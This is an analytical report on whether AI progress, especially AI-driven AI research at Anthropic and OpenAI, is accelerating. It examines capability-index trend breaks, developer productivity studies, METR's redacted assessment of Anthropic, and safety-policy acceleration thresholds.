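Suppose an index has risen by 10 points a year, and new models scatter around that line with a standard deviation of 3 points. If the pace then rises to 19 points a year, the gap between the new line and the old one grows by 9 points a year. After about eight months, a typical new model will be 6 points, or two standard deviations, above the old line, which is enough to stand out clearly.

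Even then, half of new models will fall below the 6-point mark, because they scatter around the new line too. Checking every release also makes false alarms more likely. If the pace hasn't changed, a single model has about a 2% chance of landing that far above the old line, but the chance that at least one of ten does is about 21%.

Averaging several models shortens the wait. The table assumes that they all come out at the same time and that their errors are independent.

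| Models averaged | Standard deviation of the average | Time until the gap is twice as large |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 points | 8 months |
| 4 | 1.5 points | 4 months |
| 9 | 1 point | 2.7 months |

Real models share benchmarks, so their errors are partly shared, and averaging helps less than this.

Ho and colleagues tested detection by simulating benchmark scores for many models, with abilities improving faster from a known date. They then fitted a bent line without specifying that date. With moderate noise, the method detected a doubling of the pace within two to three months when every model sped up. Raising the noise from half its usual level to four times that level made detection take about four times as long. A fourfold or eightfold acceleration was hardly quicker to detect than a doubling.

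This speed came with many false alarms. In simulations where the pace never changed, the method reported an acceleration 38% of the time on average, and between 14% and 54% depending on the noise and the period covered. If an observer thinks there is a 10% chance that the pace has doubled, an alarm should raise that estimate only to about 23%, even if the method always catches a doubling. Ho and colleagues recommend using the method to flag possible accelerations for further investigation.

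One model's score is weak evidence of a break in the trend. Claude Fable 5.2 set the latest ECI record in November 2026 with a score of 174, above the trend for earlier reasoning models, but Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, called the score "just one data point". A line rising 14 points a year from o1's score of about 143 in December 2024 reaches 169 by November 2026, so Fable 5.2 is about 5 points above it. With a standard deviation of 3 points around the line, that gap is 1.7 standard deviations.

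Published scores can also change after release. Epoch listed GPT-6 Astra at 166 in September and 169 in November. At 14 points a year, that 3-point rise equals about eleven weeks of progress. The new statistical method moved recent scores by only about one point on average, so it may not be the main reason for the rise.

### Which models, and since when?

The industry's frontier consists of whichever models set new records, so a change in its pace may come from a single company. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a thread still running in November 2026, examines each company's ECI record separately. OpenAI's pace roughly doubled in 2024, but Anthropic's didn't until late 2025, by which time OpenAI had been setting the industry's pace for a while.

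The industry's pace doubled in 2024 and Anthropic's doubled in 2025, but each company sped up only once, so this doesn't mean AI was then improving four times as fast. nostalgebraist suggests that Anthropic's break may be the same gain from large-scale reinforcement learning, arriving about a year later. Many people instead attribute it to AI agents helping with Anthropic's research. Both explanations predict the same bend, so we can't use the index to tell which is right. They lead to different forecasts, because only the second involves a feedback loop.

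The comparison group also affected how people interpreted the scores of Claude Mythos, which Anthropic announced in April 2026. Todd reported in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that Mythos was on trend by outside estimates of its ECI, but had made about six months' progress in two months on Anthropic's own version of the index, AECI. A reader pointed out that both figures came from Anthropic's scores, but the first compared Mythos with the whole industry and the second with earlier Claude models. Because Anthropic had been behind, a model could be well above the company's own trend and still be on trend for the industry.

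Todd thought the most likely explanations were chance and an unusually large training run, since Mythos cost about five times as much to use. A company can't keep enlarging its training runs at that rate, so a jump caused by a larger run would not last.

Unreleased models complicate the choice further. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) accepts that Anthropic's public models alone could show a single step at Mythos, but argues that its internal models show a faster pace. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026) redrew the same data and found that a jump plus a 1.63-fold rise in pace also fitted well.

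The start date matters for a similar reason. A baseline that ends before the 2024 break is slower, so every later period looks faster. Ho and colleagues deliberately chose a date just before reasoning models arrived, the start of September 2024, and found that a straight line fitted then would have slightly underestimated the following year's progress.

### Fixed and moving baselines

Whether AI is improving "twice as fast as before" depends on which earlier period is the baseline. If analysts keep updating the baseline to include recent data, they can miss a steady acceleration. The table shows a pace that rises by 50% every year.

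| Year | Points gained in the year | Compared with the year before | Compared with year 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | – | 1 |
| 2 | 15 | 1.5 times | 1.5 times |
| 3 | 22.5 | 1.5 times | 2.3 times |
| 4 | 33.8 | 1.5 times | 3.4 times |
| 5 | 50.6 | 1.5 times | 5.1 times |

A test that flags a break only when the pace doubles from one year to the next would never flag one, even though progress is five times as fast in year 5 as in year 1.

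Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, therefore want AI companies to use a fixed baseline. Their proposed warning threshold is progress at least five times faster than the baseline, measured over at least three months:

rate of progress = (new model's score − earlier model's score) / years between their releases

One test compared Mythos with a Claude model released 134 days earlier, which scored 16 points less. That is a gain of 44 points a year, or 2.7 times the baseline of 16 points a year. If the test had instead used a model released only 61 days before Mythos, the result would have been 3.3 times the baseline.

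Rates calculated from two models are very sensitive to noise. If each score has a standard deviation of 3 points, the difference between two scores has one of 4.2. Over 134 days, that gives the annual rate a standard deviation of about 12 points. One standard deviation either way puts Mythos at between 2.0 and 3.4 times the baseline, before allowing for error in the baseline itself. Noise of this size would often cause false alarms with a twofold threshold but rarely with a fivefold one.

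Companies would still have to agree on the baseline period. Anthropic's earlier policy referred to 2018–2024, and OpenAI's current policy refers to 2024. With Epoch's single-bend estimates, five times the baseline pace would mean 40 points a year if the baseline period came before April 2024, and 75 if it came after.

### What survives a change of units

A fixed baseline compares progress at very different levels of ability, so it needs units that mean the same at every level. Lewis objects that no capability measure has such units. ECI's units come from the shape of the curve Epoch chose. On that curve, a rise in benchmark score from 50% to 73% counts as much as a rise from 73% to 88%. On a straight line cut off at 0% and 100%, the first rise would count about 1.5 times as much as the second. Lewis notes that such a line fits the benchmark scores about as well as Epoch's curve.

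The units can give strange results. In an early version of the index, the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4 was half as large as the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5, though many people had found the first more impressive. Time horizons have the same problem. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 293 minutes and Opus 4.6 had one of 719, so if every minute counts equally, the 426-minute gain from that one update was larger than all previous progress in AI.

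Lewis argues that ECI, which has risen in straight lines, and time horizons, which have grown exponentially, show essentially the same trend on different scales. Each doubling of the horizon corresponds to solving about 6 percentage points more of METR's tasks, so a steady rise in the share of tasks solved is exponential growth in hours. Converting ECI into hours doesn't produce more meaningful units. Naam found that such conversions gave 80% horizons 41 times longer than Google's measurements of its own internal work.

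Some conclusions hold on any scale that keeps the models in the same order. They include which of two models is better, when one company caught up with another, and which company moved faster between the same two levels of ability.

A smooth change of scale also preserves the size of a sudden break, because it stretches the scale by almost the same amount just below a given point as just above it. If the pace doubles at that point on one scale, it doubles there on the other. Evidence of gradual acceleration depends more on the choice of scale, because rescaling can turn a straight line into a curve that bends upward, or the reverse. The roughly twofold break in 2024 is therefore a more robust finding than any claim that the pace has been rising steadily.

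Lewis would reply that the scale itself isn't smooth, because researchers built it by combining different tests. Many benchmarks for mathematics, programming and multi-step reasoning appeared in 2024, just as developers began training models for those skills. Benchmarks released from 2024 onwards have slopes about 1.5 times as steep on average as earlier ones. METR's task set has a similar discontinuity where very short tasks give way to longer ones, near the point where progress appears to speed up.

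Small gains in reliability matter more on long tasks than on short ones, so steady progress could look faster when a measure moves from short tasks to long ones. ECI and METR's horizons might then show the same break because they share this flaw, while WeirdML, a single benchmark, would show none. Lewis calls the evidence for this far from conclusive, since a real acceleration would produce much the same pattern.

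The companies' separate records provide a partial check, because a seam at one level of ability should bend every company's line when its models reach that level. OpenAI's line bent around the release of o1-mini, which scores 137 on ECI. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 138 on Anthropic's version of the index in February 2025, but Anthropic's line didn't bend until late that year. The two versions aren't strictly comparable, but a seam at a single level is hard to reconcile with that delay. The delay doesn't rule out Lewis's other suggestion, that newer benchmarks favour models trained for reasoning, because each company's line would then bend when the company adopted that training on a large scale.

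## Studies of whether AI speeds up software work

Better AI can speed up AI research only if it helps researchers get more done. If skilled people work no faster with AI, this feedback loop is weak, however high the AI's capability scores. Most studies of this effect are of programmers, because programming is a large part of AI research and leaves detailed records.

Benchmarks can't replace such studies. SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark built from real software projects. According to METR's *Notes*, recent AI agents passed its tests on many problems, but the projects' maintainers would have rejected about half of the passing solutions. Someone has to spend time finding and fixing the faults.

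### METR's 2025 trial

Early experiments suggested that AI speeds up programming. In *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity*, Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues (2023) asked programmers to write a simple web server as quickly as possible. Those with GitHub Copilot, which suggests code as the programmer types, finished 56% faster. But the task was small and required no knowledge of an existing project, so it was a poor stand-in for professional work.

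For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), Becker, Rush and colleagues recruited 16 developers who had worked on large, mature open-source projects for about five years on average. The developers supplied 246 tasks their projects needed, averaging two hours each, and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then used a simulated coin flip to decide whether AI was allowed on each task. When it was allowed, the developers mostly used Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, but they could work without AI if they thought it wouldn't help.

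| Source of estimate | Effect of AI on time per task |
|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | 39% less |
| Machine-learning experts' forecast | 38% less |
| Developers' forecast | 24% less |
| Developers' estimate afterwards | 20% less |
| Measured result | 19% more |

The 95% confidence interval for the measured result runs from 2% to 39% more time, so the trial is fairly good evidence that AI slowed these developers down, but poor evidence of how much.

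Screen recordings showed that developers using AI spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up. But they also had to write prompts, wait for answers and check the results, and they accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions. They knew their projects extremely well, including many unwritten conventions, so AI could add little to what they knew. Becker and colleagues warned that the result might not apply to new projects or to people working on unfamiliar code.

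The trial is also weak evidence about current AI, which can finish far longer tasks than the models used in the trial could. Its more lasting finding is that experienced people were wrong even about whether AI sped up or slowed down their own work.

### Why the trial became harder to repeat

METR began a second experiment in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reported that AI now seemed to save time, although neither group's result rules out that it had no effect. The ten developers who had returned from the first trial took 18% less time with AI (interval from 38% less to 9% more). The new recruits took 4% less (from 15% less to 9% more).

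Both figures probably understate the benefit. Some developers refused to take part because they would have had to do half of their tasks without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which made refusing easier. Among those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it.

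A study can miss most of AI's effect if developers hold back the tasks where it helps most. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take ten hours by hand, and AI would save 5% of the time on five of them and 80% on the others. Across all ten, AI saves 42.5%. If the developer submits only the first five, even a perfectly run experiment will find a saving of 5%.

Some participants also ran several AI agents at once, or did unrelated work while an agent was running, so they found it hard to say how long a task had taken. The refusals suggest that AI had become more useful, but they are weak evidence that it made work faster. Some developers in the first trial had said that working with AI took less effort, which could make people want to keep using it even if it saved no time.

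A newer design gives every participant AI, so nobody has to be excluded for refusing to work without it. In a pilot for METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), people had eight hours of active working time to make a script for fine-tuning a model run faster, using either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5, assigned at random. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. This compares two models, so it doesn't show how much faster people work with AI than without it. The task also has an easily measured result, which suits AI. But repeating the test with each new generation of models could show whether the gain per generation is growing.

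### More code, but fewer extra releases

Researchers can also study records of ordinary work without asking anyone to give up AI. But people choose when and how much to use it, and keen or productive people may choose differently from others.

He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, studied 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer had set a goal of doubling output with AI within a year. The measure of output was pull requests (proposed changes to the code). The monthly average per active developer rose from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, a 2.09-fold increase.

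To estimate AI's share of this increase, He and colleagues measured how much each developer's output changed after they started using AI, then subtracted the change over the same months among coworkers whose AI use had not changed. This gave a gain of about 1.5 times. The rest of the increase reached everyone at once in early 2026. It could have come from better models and automated code review, or from something unrelated to AI, so AI's total effect was probably between 1.5 and 2.1 times. Even the lower figure is uncertain, because two stricter methods found average gains from adopting AI of only 14% and 18%. He and colleagues think those methods underestimate gains that grow with use.

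Developers don't seem to have met the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces. The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, and the share of pull requests that undid earlier changes did not rise. But the number of pull requests tripled while the number of reviewers rose by only half, so each reviewer handled twice as many. The share that received any human review fell from 89% to 68% as AI took over much of the checking. These measures could have missed defects that take a long time to surface.

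The gains were largest among people who used AI most. AI users did not clearly gain more than non-users after three major model releases, but this comparison is weak because only 36 developers were still working without AI by the last release. If growing use explains most of the increase, output will level off once everyone uses AI heavily. Someone who saw only the doubling could mistake a one-off jump for a lasting increase in pace.

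*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) followed software work further towards the finished product, using data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code. It matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier, because many developers who appeared not to use AI may have been using it privately. The table shows the combined effect of three generations of tools: autocomplete, agents that work alongside a developer, and agents that work alone.

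| Type of output | Output with AI, compared with none |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases (versions published for use) | 1.3 times |

Coding activity, measured in commits, rose by 180%, but releases rose by only 30%. Similarly, more new apps appeared on major app marketplaces, but the total use of new apps in their first three months did not increase. Demirer and colleagues can't tell whether the extra apps were poor or people had not found them yet.

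Lines of code are an especially bad measure of productivity. Kwa (2026) looked at ten developers from METR's 2025 trial who had worked both with and without AI. They wrote roughly 1.2 to 2.6 times as many lines per task when they could use AI, even though AI made people slower in that trial.

The GitHub estimates may be somewhat high. For autocomplete alone, Demirer and colleagues found 40% more commits, while earlier field experiments found a productivity gain of about 26%. Their study also leaves out software that companies write for internal use, which includes much of the code for AI research. But other data also show a bottleneck after the coding stage. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026), a study of 718 firms, found that coding gains did not fully carry through to software output. After firms adopted AI agents, reviews took longer and more changes needed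 revision.

### When only part of a job speeds up

Under Amdahl's law, the part of a job that AI doesn't speed up limits how much faster the whole job can get. If AI makes half the work ten times as fast, the whole job becomes only about 1.8 times as fast.

In general, if a share p of the original working time becomes s times faster:

overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

| Share of the job that AI speeds up | That share twice as fast | Ten times as fast | Instant |
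|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1.1 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| 50% | 1.3 | 1.8 | 2 |
| 75% | 1.6 | 3.1 | 4 |
| 90% | 1.8 | 5.3 | 10 |

Doubling the speed of 90% of a job saves as much time as making half of it ten times faster. Modest help with choosing and interpreting experiments could therefore speed up AI research more than another large improvement in coding.

The share p in the formula has to be the share of time that coding would take without AI. METR (2026) gives the example of a researcher who spends four hours coding with AI and four in meetings. If AI makes the coding four times faster, the same coding would take 16 hours without AI and the whole day's work would take 20, so p is 80% and the overall speedup is 2.5 times. Using coding's current share of 50% would give a speedup of only 1.6 times.

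This calculation assumes that extra code can't make up for a shortage of other work. If it partly can, the gain is larger. In Kwa's simplest model, making half the work ten times faster raises output by a factor of √10, or about 3.2. Demirer and colleagues found much less flexibility in software production, estimating an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between the output of one stage and human effort at the next. If the two count equally at the start and human effort stays fixed, even unlimited code would raise output at the next stage by only 26%.

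AI companies may be able to shift effort more easily than the average developer on GitHub, and AI may take over the later stages too, either of which would weaken the bottleneck.

### How accurate are people's own estimates?

In METR's 2025 trial, developers overestimated AI's effect on their speed by about 40 percentage points. *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (2026) notes that participants in the Copilot experiment underestimated it, guessing a gain of about 35% when the measured gain was 56%. The Copilot task was short and self-contained, while METR's developers worked in large projects where checking and fixing the AI's code took up time.

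Self-reported gains tend to be high across published studies. In the review *Vibe Coding* (2026), self-reported and vendor-reported gains are at the top of the range and independent measurements are at the bottom, with extremes about 70 percentage points apart. The studies cover different people and tools, so not all of that gap is error. Survey wording can also hide slowdowns. *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results* (2026) points out that if a survey asks people whether they agree that AI made them more productive, those who became slower may disagree, which is the same answer as those who saw no change would give.

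The largest gains in recent self-reports are often gains in speed. In early 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, who reported a median speed-up of 3 times but a gain of only 1.4 to 2 times in the value of their work. Both answers can be true, because AI lets people quickly build things they would not otherwise have built. For one METR employee, such tasks made up about 47% of the estimated work in a small sample. Speed is therefore a poor measure of how much AI adds to research, and the same caution applies to the fourfold productivity gain that Anthropic's staff reported.

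METR's staff, who knew about the 2025 trial, gave lower estimates of value than any other group in the survey. Seven respondents claimed at least tenfold gains on two or more measures of value. METR could examine public work by two of them and was confident that both had overstated their gains.

Newer evidence makes it more likely that AI speeds people up, but it doesn't show that they have become better at estimating the speed-up. The gain of about 1.5 times that He and colleagues measured falls within the survey's range for value, but it comes from different people and counts pull requests. METR knows of only one field experiment that compared self-reports with measurements for the same people, its own 2025 trial. Developers in that trial thought AI had made them 1.25 times as fast when it had slowed them to 0.84 times their speed without it, an overestimate by a factor of about 1.5. The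 same error in the 2026 survey would mean that the reported threefold speed-up was about twofold, but nobody knows whether it applies there.

Self-reports could still help track change, since an error that stays the same every year would cancel out. The median respondent put the gain in value at 1.3 times for March 2025 and 2 times for March 2026, a rise of about 50%. But respondents gave both answers in 2026, so the 2025 figure depends on memory. For March 2027, the median forecast was 2.5 times, a further rise of only 25%.

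## Measurements from inside the AI companies

If AI is speeding up its own development, the effect should appear first inside a few companies, where researchers use models that nobody else has. During 2026 Anthropic let METR examine its internal records, OpenAI published two sets of figures on how its researchers work, and Google released a smaller amount of data. This evidence bears more directly on the feedback loop than any benchmark or outside trial does. But the companies decide what to release, and outsiders can check very little of it.

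### METR's assessment of Anthropic

A METR team equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff studied Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. They interviewed about fifteen employees and examined data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The team worked from records and interviews and did not try the unreleased models itself, as Brinsa (2026) notes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*.

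The main measurement that METR could publish uses AECI, Anthropic's version of ECI.

| Analysis | Pace compared with before October 2025 |
|---|---|
| Main AECI analysis | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other ways of analysing AECI | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Including all developers' models | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgment | about 2 times; 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised it |

The 95% interval accounts only for error in each model's score, not for uncertainty about which models belong in the fit or how task difficulty is distributed. When METR changed the assumption about difficulty, the result ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well. A result of 1.1 would mean almost no acceleration. AECI therefore makes a faster pace likely, but it can't establish a doubling without the other evidence METR saw.

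The index has its own problems. According to the explainer *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, it draws on hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal to Anthropic, and few results link the internal benchmarks to the public ones. METR also warned that Anthropic's models are nearing the top score on more and more of the index's benchmarks, which leaves fewer benchmarks that can measure further improvement.

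The drop from 1.9 to 1.4 when METR added other developers' models has two possible explanations. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, in which case some of the later rise was catching up and 1.4 is more accurate. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do, which would make 1.9, the figure for its models alone, the better guide.

The cause of the faster pace is harder to establish. METR was confident that it was not faster growth in training compute, which counts against Todd's suggestion that an unusually large training run explained the jump to Claude Mythos. METR thought factors other than AI had probably played a large part in late 2025, but guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026. If the pace has doubled, AI alone would, at that share, have raised it to about 1.8 times the old rate.

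Anthropic's employees did not agree on the cause either. One said that people now test far more ideas with AI, including experiments they used to skip because each took a day or two to build. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. Both could be right, since new staff with AI can try more ideas than new staff without it, and no experiment separated the two effects. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training on its own, though researchers described "signs of life".

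### Internal models and public ones

METR dated each model from the day most Anthropic employees could use it. This puts models that Anthropic never released on the same timeline as public ones. According to Mowshowitz, the estimated acceleration was about 1.7 times in the documentation for a Haiku model, and adding recent internal models raised it to about 1.9 times.

The user dprkay noticed that two of the internal models have the same dates as public ones, and took them to be different versions of the same models. The scores in each pair differ by only 1.6 to 1.7 points, about three weeks of progress at the recent rate of 29 points a year. Two versions of the same model provide little independent evidence of a trend, since whatever made one good probably made the other good too.

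People who follow only public releases see progress late, but its pace looks different to them only if the delay changes. If every model comes out three months after employees get it, a graph of public progress has the same slope as one of internal progress, shifted three months later. If the delay instead grew from one month to three over a year, the public would see twelve months of internal progress spread over fourteen, and the pace would look about 14% slower than it was.

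A sustained doubling at Anthropic should therefore eventually show up in the public indices. Epoch AI finds that the industry's frontier has risen in a straight line since September 2024, by 14 points a year. If Anthropic is now the leader and its public models keep gaining 29 points a year, they will be about 15 points above that line within a year. The two indices use slightly different scales, but a gap that large would still be easy to see. If it doesn't appear, that would be good evidence that the doubling was temporary or specific to Anthropic's benchmarks.

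### How much a withheld case can show

Under the agreement, Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so. Anthropic redacted most of METR's best evidence. Bot Mutiny lists the kinds of material that METR saw but could not describe: key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

Anthropic said it made the redactions because the material could help other AI developers go faster. Brinsa reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that they made METR's work harder to check. If that was the real reason for the redactions, it is weak evidence for the acceleration, because records of methods that don't work would be less useful to a competitor. But it would also be a convenient reason to give. Chan and Huamani (2026) reported in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI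 development amid slowdown calls* that the company was preparing to sell shares to the public while its chief executive called for the industry to slow down. Rapid progress might please investors and alarm regulators, so it isn't clear whether Anthropic would have wanted the published evidence to suggest faster or slower progress.

METR's verdict is weaker evidence if METR was likely to reach it by mistake. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 40% chance that Anthropic's pace has doubled, and that METR would report a doubling 80% of the time if it were real. If METR would also report a doubling 20% of the time when there wasn't one, the verdict should raise the reader's estimate to 73%. If that error rate were 40%, the estimate should rise only to 57%.

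METR appears to have been fairly careful. It took no payment, although Anthropic gave it free tokens. A colleague without a conflict of interest reviewed the work of a team member who had declined a job offer from Anthropic. The result also differed from what people close to the subject had predicted. According to Mowshowitz, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. However, METR acknowledged that it could lose access to companies later if it criticised redactions. Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between capabilities and safety before METR had reached any conclusion.

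Publishing all the evidence would not have settled the question. METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to read it. Outsiders also have more reason to trust METR's finding of a faster pace, because a published index supports it, though the index is rough. Almost no public evidence supports the 80% attribution or METR's finding, as Lorica (2026) summarises it in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, that no obvious bottleneck would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

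Companies have begun to publish pretraining loss, an internal measure that competitors can't easily exploit. It shows how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of its training, so lower is better. OpenAI published its loss trend in November 2026, and *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) responded with Anthropic's. Pretraining loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, which comes later. If better reinforcement learning caused the acceleration, the loss curve could keep falling at its old pace while AECI rose twice as fast.

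### Has Anthropic crossed its own threshold?

Anthropic's safety policy, in the version that took effect in July 2026, defines a threshold for dramatic acceleration. It has two conditions:

- Anthropic observes or expects overall capabilities to be improving twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research.
- The increase is plausibly due to AI automating the research, rather than to faster growth in computing power or other inputs.

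In its public risk report in August, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research significantly, but by less than a factor of two. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) adds that Claude was by then writing a large majority of the code that Anthropic merged into its production software. According to Brinsa, the private version of the report was less definite. Anthropic's central estimate was just under two, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but it also considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in the private report, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

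METR (2026) also criticised Anthropic's February risk report, finding that it did not adequately support its conclusion. One objection was that the argument overlooked the possibility of AI speeding up research substantially before it could do all of it. METR thought the report's staff survey provided little evidence about the overall risk. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers the August report, METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the early-warning threshold.

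In early November, Anthropic wrote in the filing for its share sale that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatic acceleration. Cotra (2026) replied in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic appeared to have met the threshold already, based on METR's findings and the policy's definition.

The answer partly depends on the baseline. METR compared the recent pace with the pace from March 2024 to October 2025, which may have been a slow period for Anthropic. The policy's baseline is the company's fastest sustained rate before AI helped much. If that rate was 20% higher than METR's baseline, then 1.9 times METR's baseline is about 1.6 times the policy's. The policy also refers to overall capabilities, while METR measured progress on well-specified tasks, where AI has been improving fastest.

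The policy's wording about causes favours Cotra, because it requires only that the increase be plausibly attributable to AI. METR's central estimates, at 1.8, would fall just short if AI had to produce the whole doubling by itself, but an 80% share easily meets the actual requirement. The first condition also covers a pace that Anthropic only expects, so the company could meet it before any index shows a doubling.

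On METR's central estimates, Anthropic has probably crossed the threshold. No available measurement can distinguish 1.97 from 2, or even 1.6 from 2 with much confidence. An early warning is meant to prompt action before the proof is complete, so it makes little sense to wait for a more precise measurement.

### Cotra's uplift calculation

Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted version. The calculation works backwards from the overall doubling to how much faster Anthropic's researchers must be working.

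Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the gains from better algorithms. When two quantities multiply, their growth rates on a logarithmic scale add up. Suppose training compute supplied a share c of the old rate of progress, and still grows at the same speed. For total progress to become T times as fast, software progress must speed up by this factor:

software speed-up = (T − c) / (1 − c)

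With c at 40% and T at 2, the answer is 1.6/0.6, or about 2.7. Cotra's range of 2.5 to 3 corresponds to compute supplying between a third and a half of progress.

Software research needs both labour and computing power for experiments. In a Cobb–Douglas model that weights the two equally, research output rises with the square root of labour when computing power is fixed. Making software progress 2.7 times as fast then takes about seven times as much labour (2.7² ≈ 7). Cotra raises this estimate to perhaps ten times, because faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, but adds that the true figure could be much higher or lower.

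A tenfold uplift here means that each researcher gets ten days of work done in one. That is a stronger claim than saying each researcher has become a team of ten, because a team would duplicate work and have to coordinate. Each of the claim's assumptions can change the result a lot.

**The overall pace.** The table shows the labour uplift needed before any allowance for ideas getting harder to find.

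| Overall pace due to AI | Compute supplies 30% | Compute supplies 40% | Compute supplies 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 times | 2.5 | 2.8 | 3.2 |
| 1.8 times | 4.6 | 5.4 | 6.8 |
| 2 times | 5.9 | 7.1 | 9 |
| 3 times | 15 | 19 | 25 |

The share supplied by compute makes only a modest difference to the estimated uplift. The overall pace matters far more, and METR would not have been surprised by any value from 1.3 to 3. Crediting AI with only 80% of the acceleration lowers the uplift from 7.1 to 5.4. If the true pace is 1.4, the figure METR got with all developers' models, researchers would need to be only about three times as productive.

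**Labour and experiments.** The required uplift falls from 7 to about 4 if labour counts for 70% of research output instead of half, and rises to 26 if it counts for 30%. It also falls if labour can more easily substitute for experiments, to about 5 with an elasticity of 2 and equal weights. With an elasticity of 0.5, no uplift would be enough, because even unlimited labour could only double research output, short of the required 2.7-fold increase.

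AI may also get more out of each experiment. If this made Anthropic's experimental computing power 1.5 times as productive, labour would have to increase about 4.7-fold instead of 7.1-fold. In her simple model, Cotra credits all of that gain to labour.

Some evidence suggests that computing power is scarce. On 7 August, OpenAI restricted where its researchers could run its new Astra model, for security reasons. Their use of computing power for training experiments with Astra-class models fell by 59% in the following week, but other models took up about 85% of what this freed, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026). Researchers evidently had other experiments waiting. This is consistent with more labour alone having limited effect, though a week's data from one company is too little to estimate the elasticity.

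Raising the uplift from seven to ten may not be enough. Under the square-root rule, it allows for research becoming only about 19% harder. Cunningham and colleagues estimated that efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year, which implies that every doubling of efficiency makes the next one twice as hard. If software progress ran at 2.7 times the old pace, research would be an extra 19% harder after about five weeks. To sustain that pace, the uplift would have to be about 18 after three months and about 44 after six.

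An uplift of 44 is hard to believe, so at least one assumption is probably wrong. The difficulty of finding new ideas may be rising more slowly than that estimate implies, AI may be making experiments more productive, or the acceleration may be smaller than METR thinks. Either of the first two would strengthen the case for further acceleration, while the third would weaken it.

Cotra's answer roughly matches what Anthropic's staff reported. In informal Slack polls, they put their average speed-up from the best internal model at about 12 times in October. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence, and people tend to overestimate their own speed. The match also means less than it seems to, because reasonable assumptions give answers from about 3 to over 40 times.

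More objective measures suggest a lower figure, or are at least consistent with one. Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa calculated that this implies a more than twofold uplift from coding agents alone, if each line is as good and as concise as before, though some colleagues at METR disagree. The assumption that code is still as concise is doubtful, because developers in METR's 2025 trial wrote up to 2.6 times as many lines per task when they could use AI. Wordiness on that scale would reduce the eightfold increase to about threefold.

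Anthropic also estimates how much of its research Claude leads, meaning that Claude completes most of a task from a broad prompt while people supervise. It proposed measuring this in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, along with oversight of AI agents and the allocation of computing power. Claude's share rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). The estimate weights tasks by human working time and relies partly on Claude's own ratings. If the 26% took no human time and the rest went at its old speed, the research as a whole would go only 1.35 times as fast. For a tenfold uplift, the other 74% would also have to go at least seven times as fast. The share may have risen a lot between August and October, but these figures still fit a smaller uplift better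 than a tenfold one.

### OpenAI's records of delegated work

OpenAI has published more detail than Anthropic about what its researchers do with AI. In September 2026 it reported reaching its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Its next goal is to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

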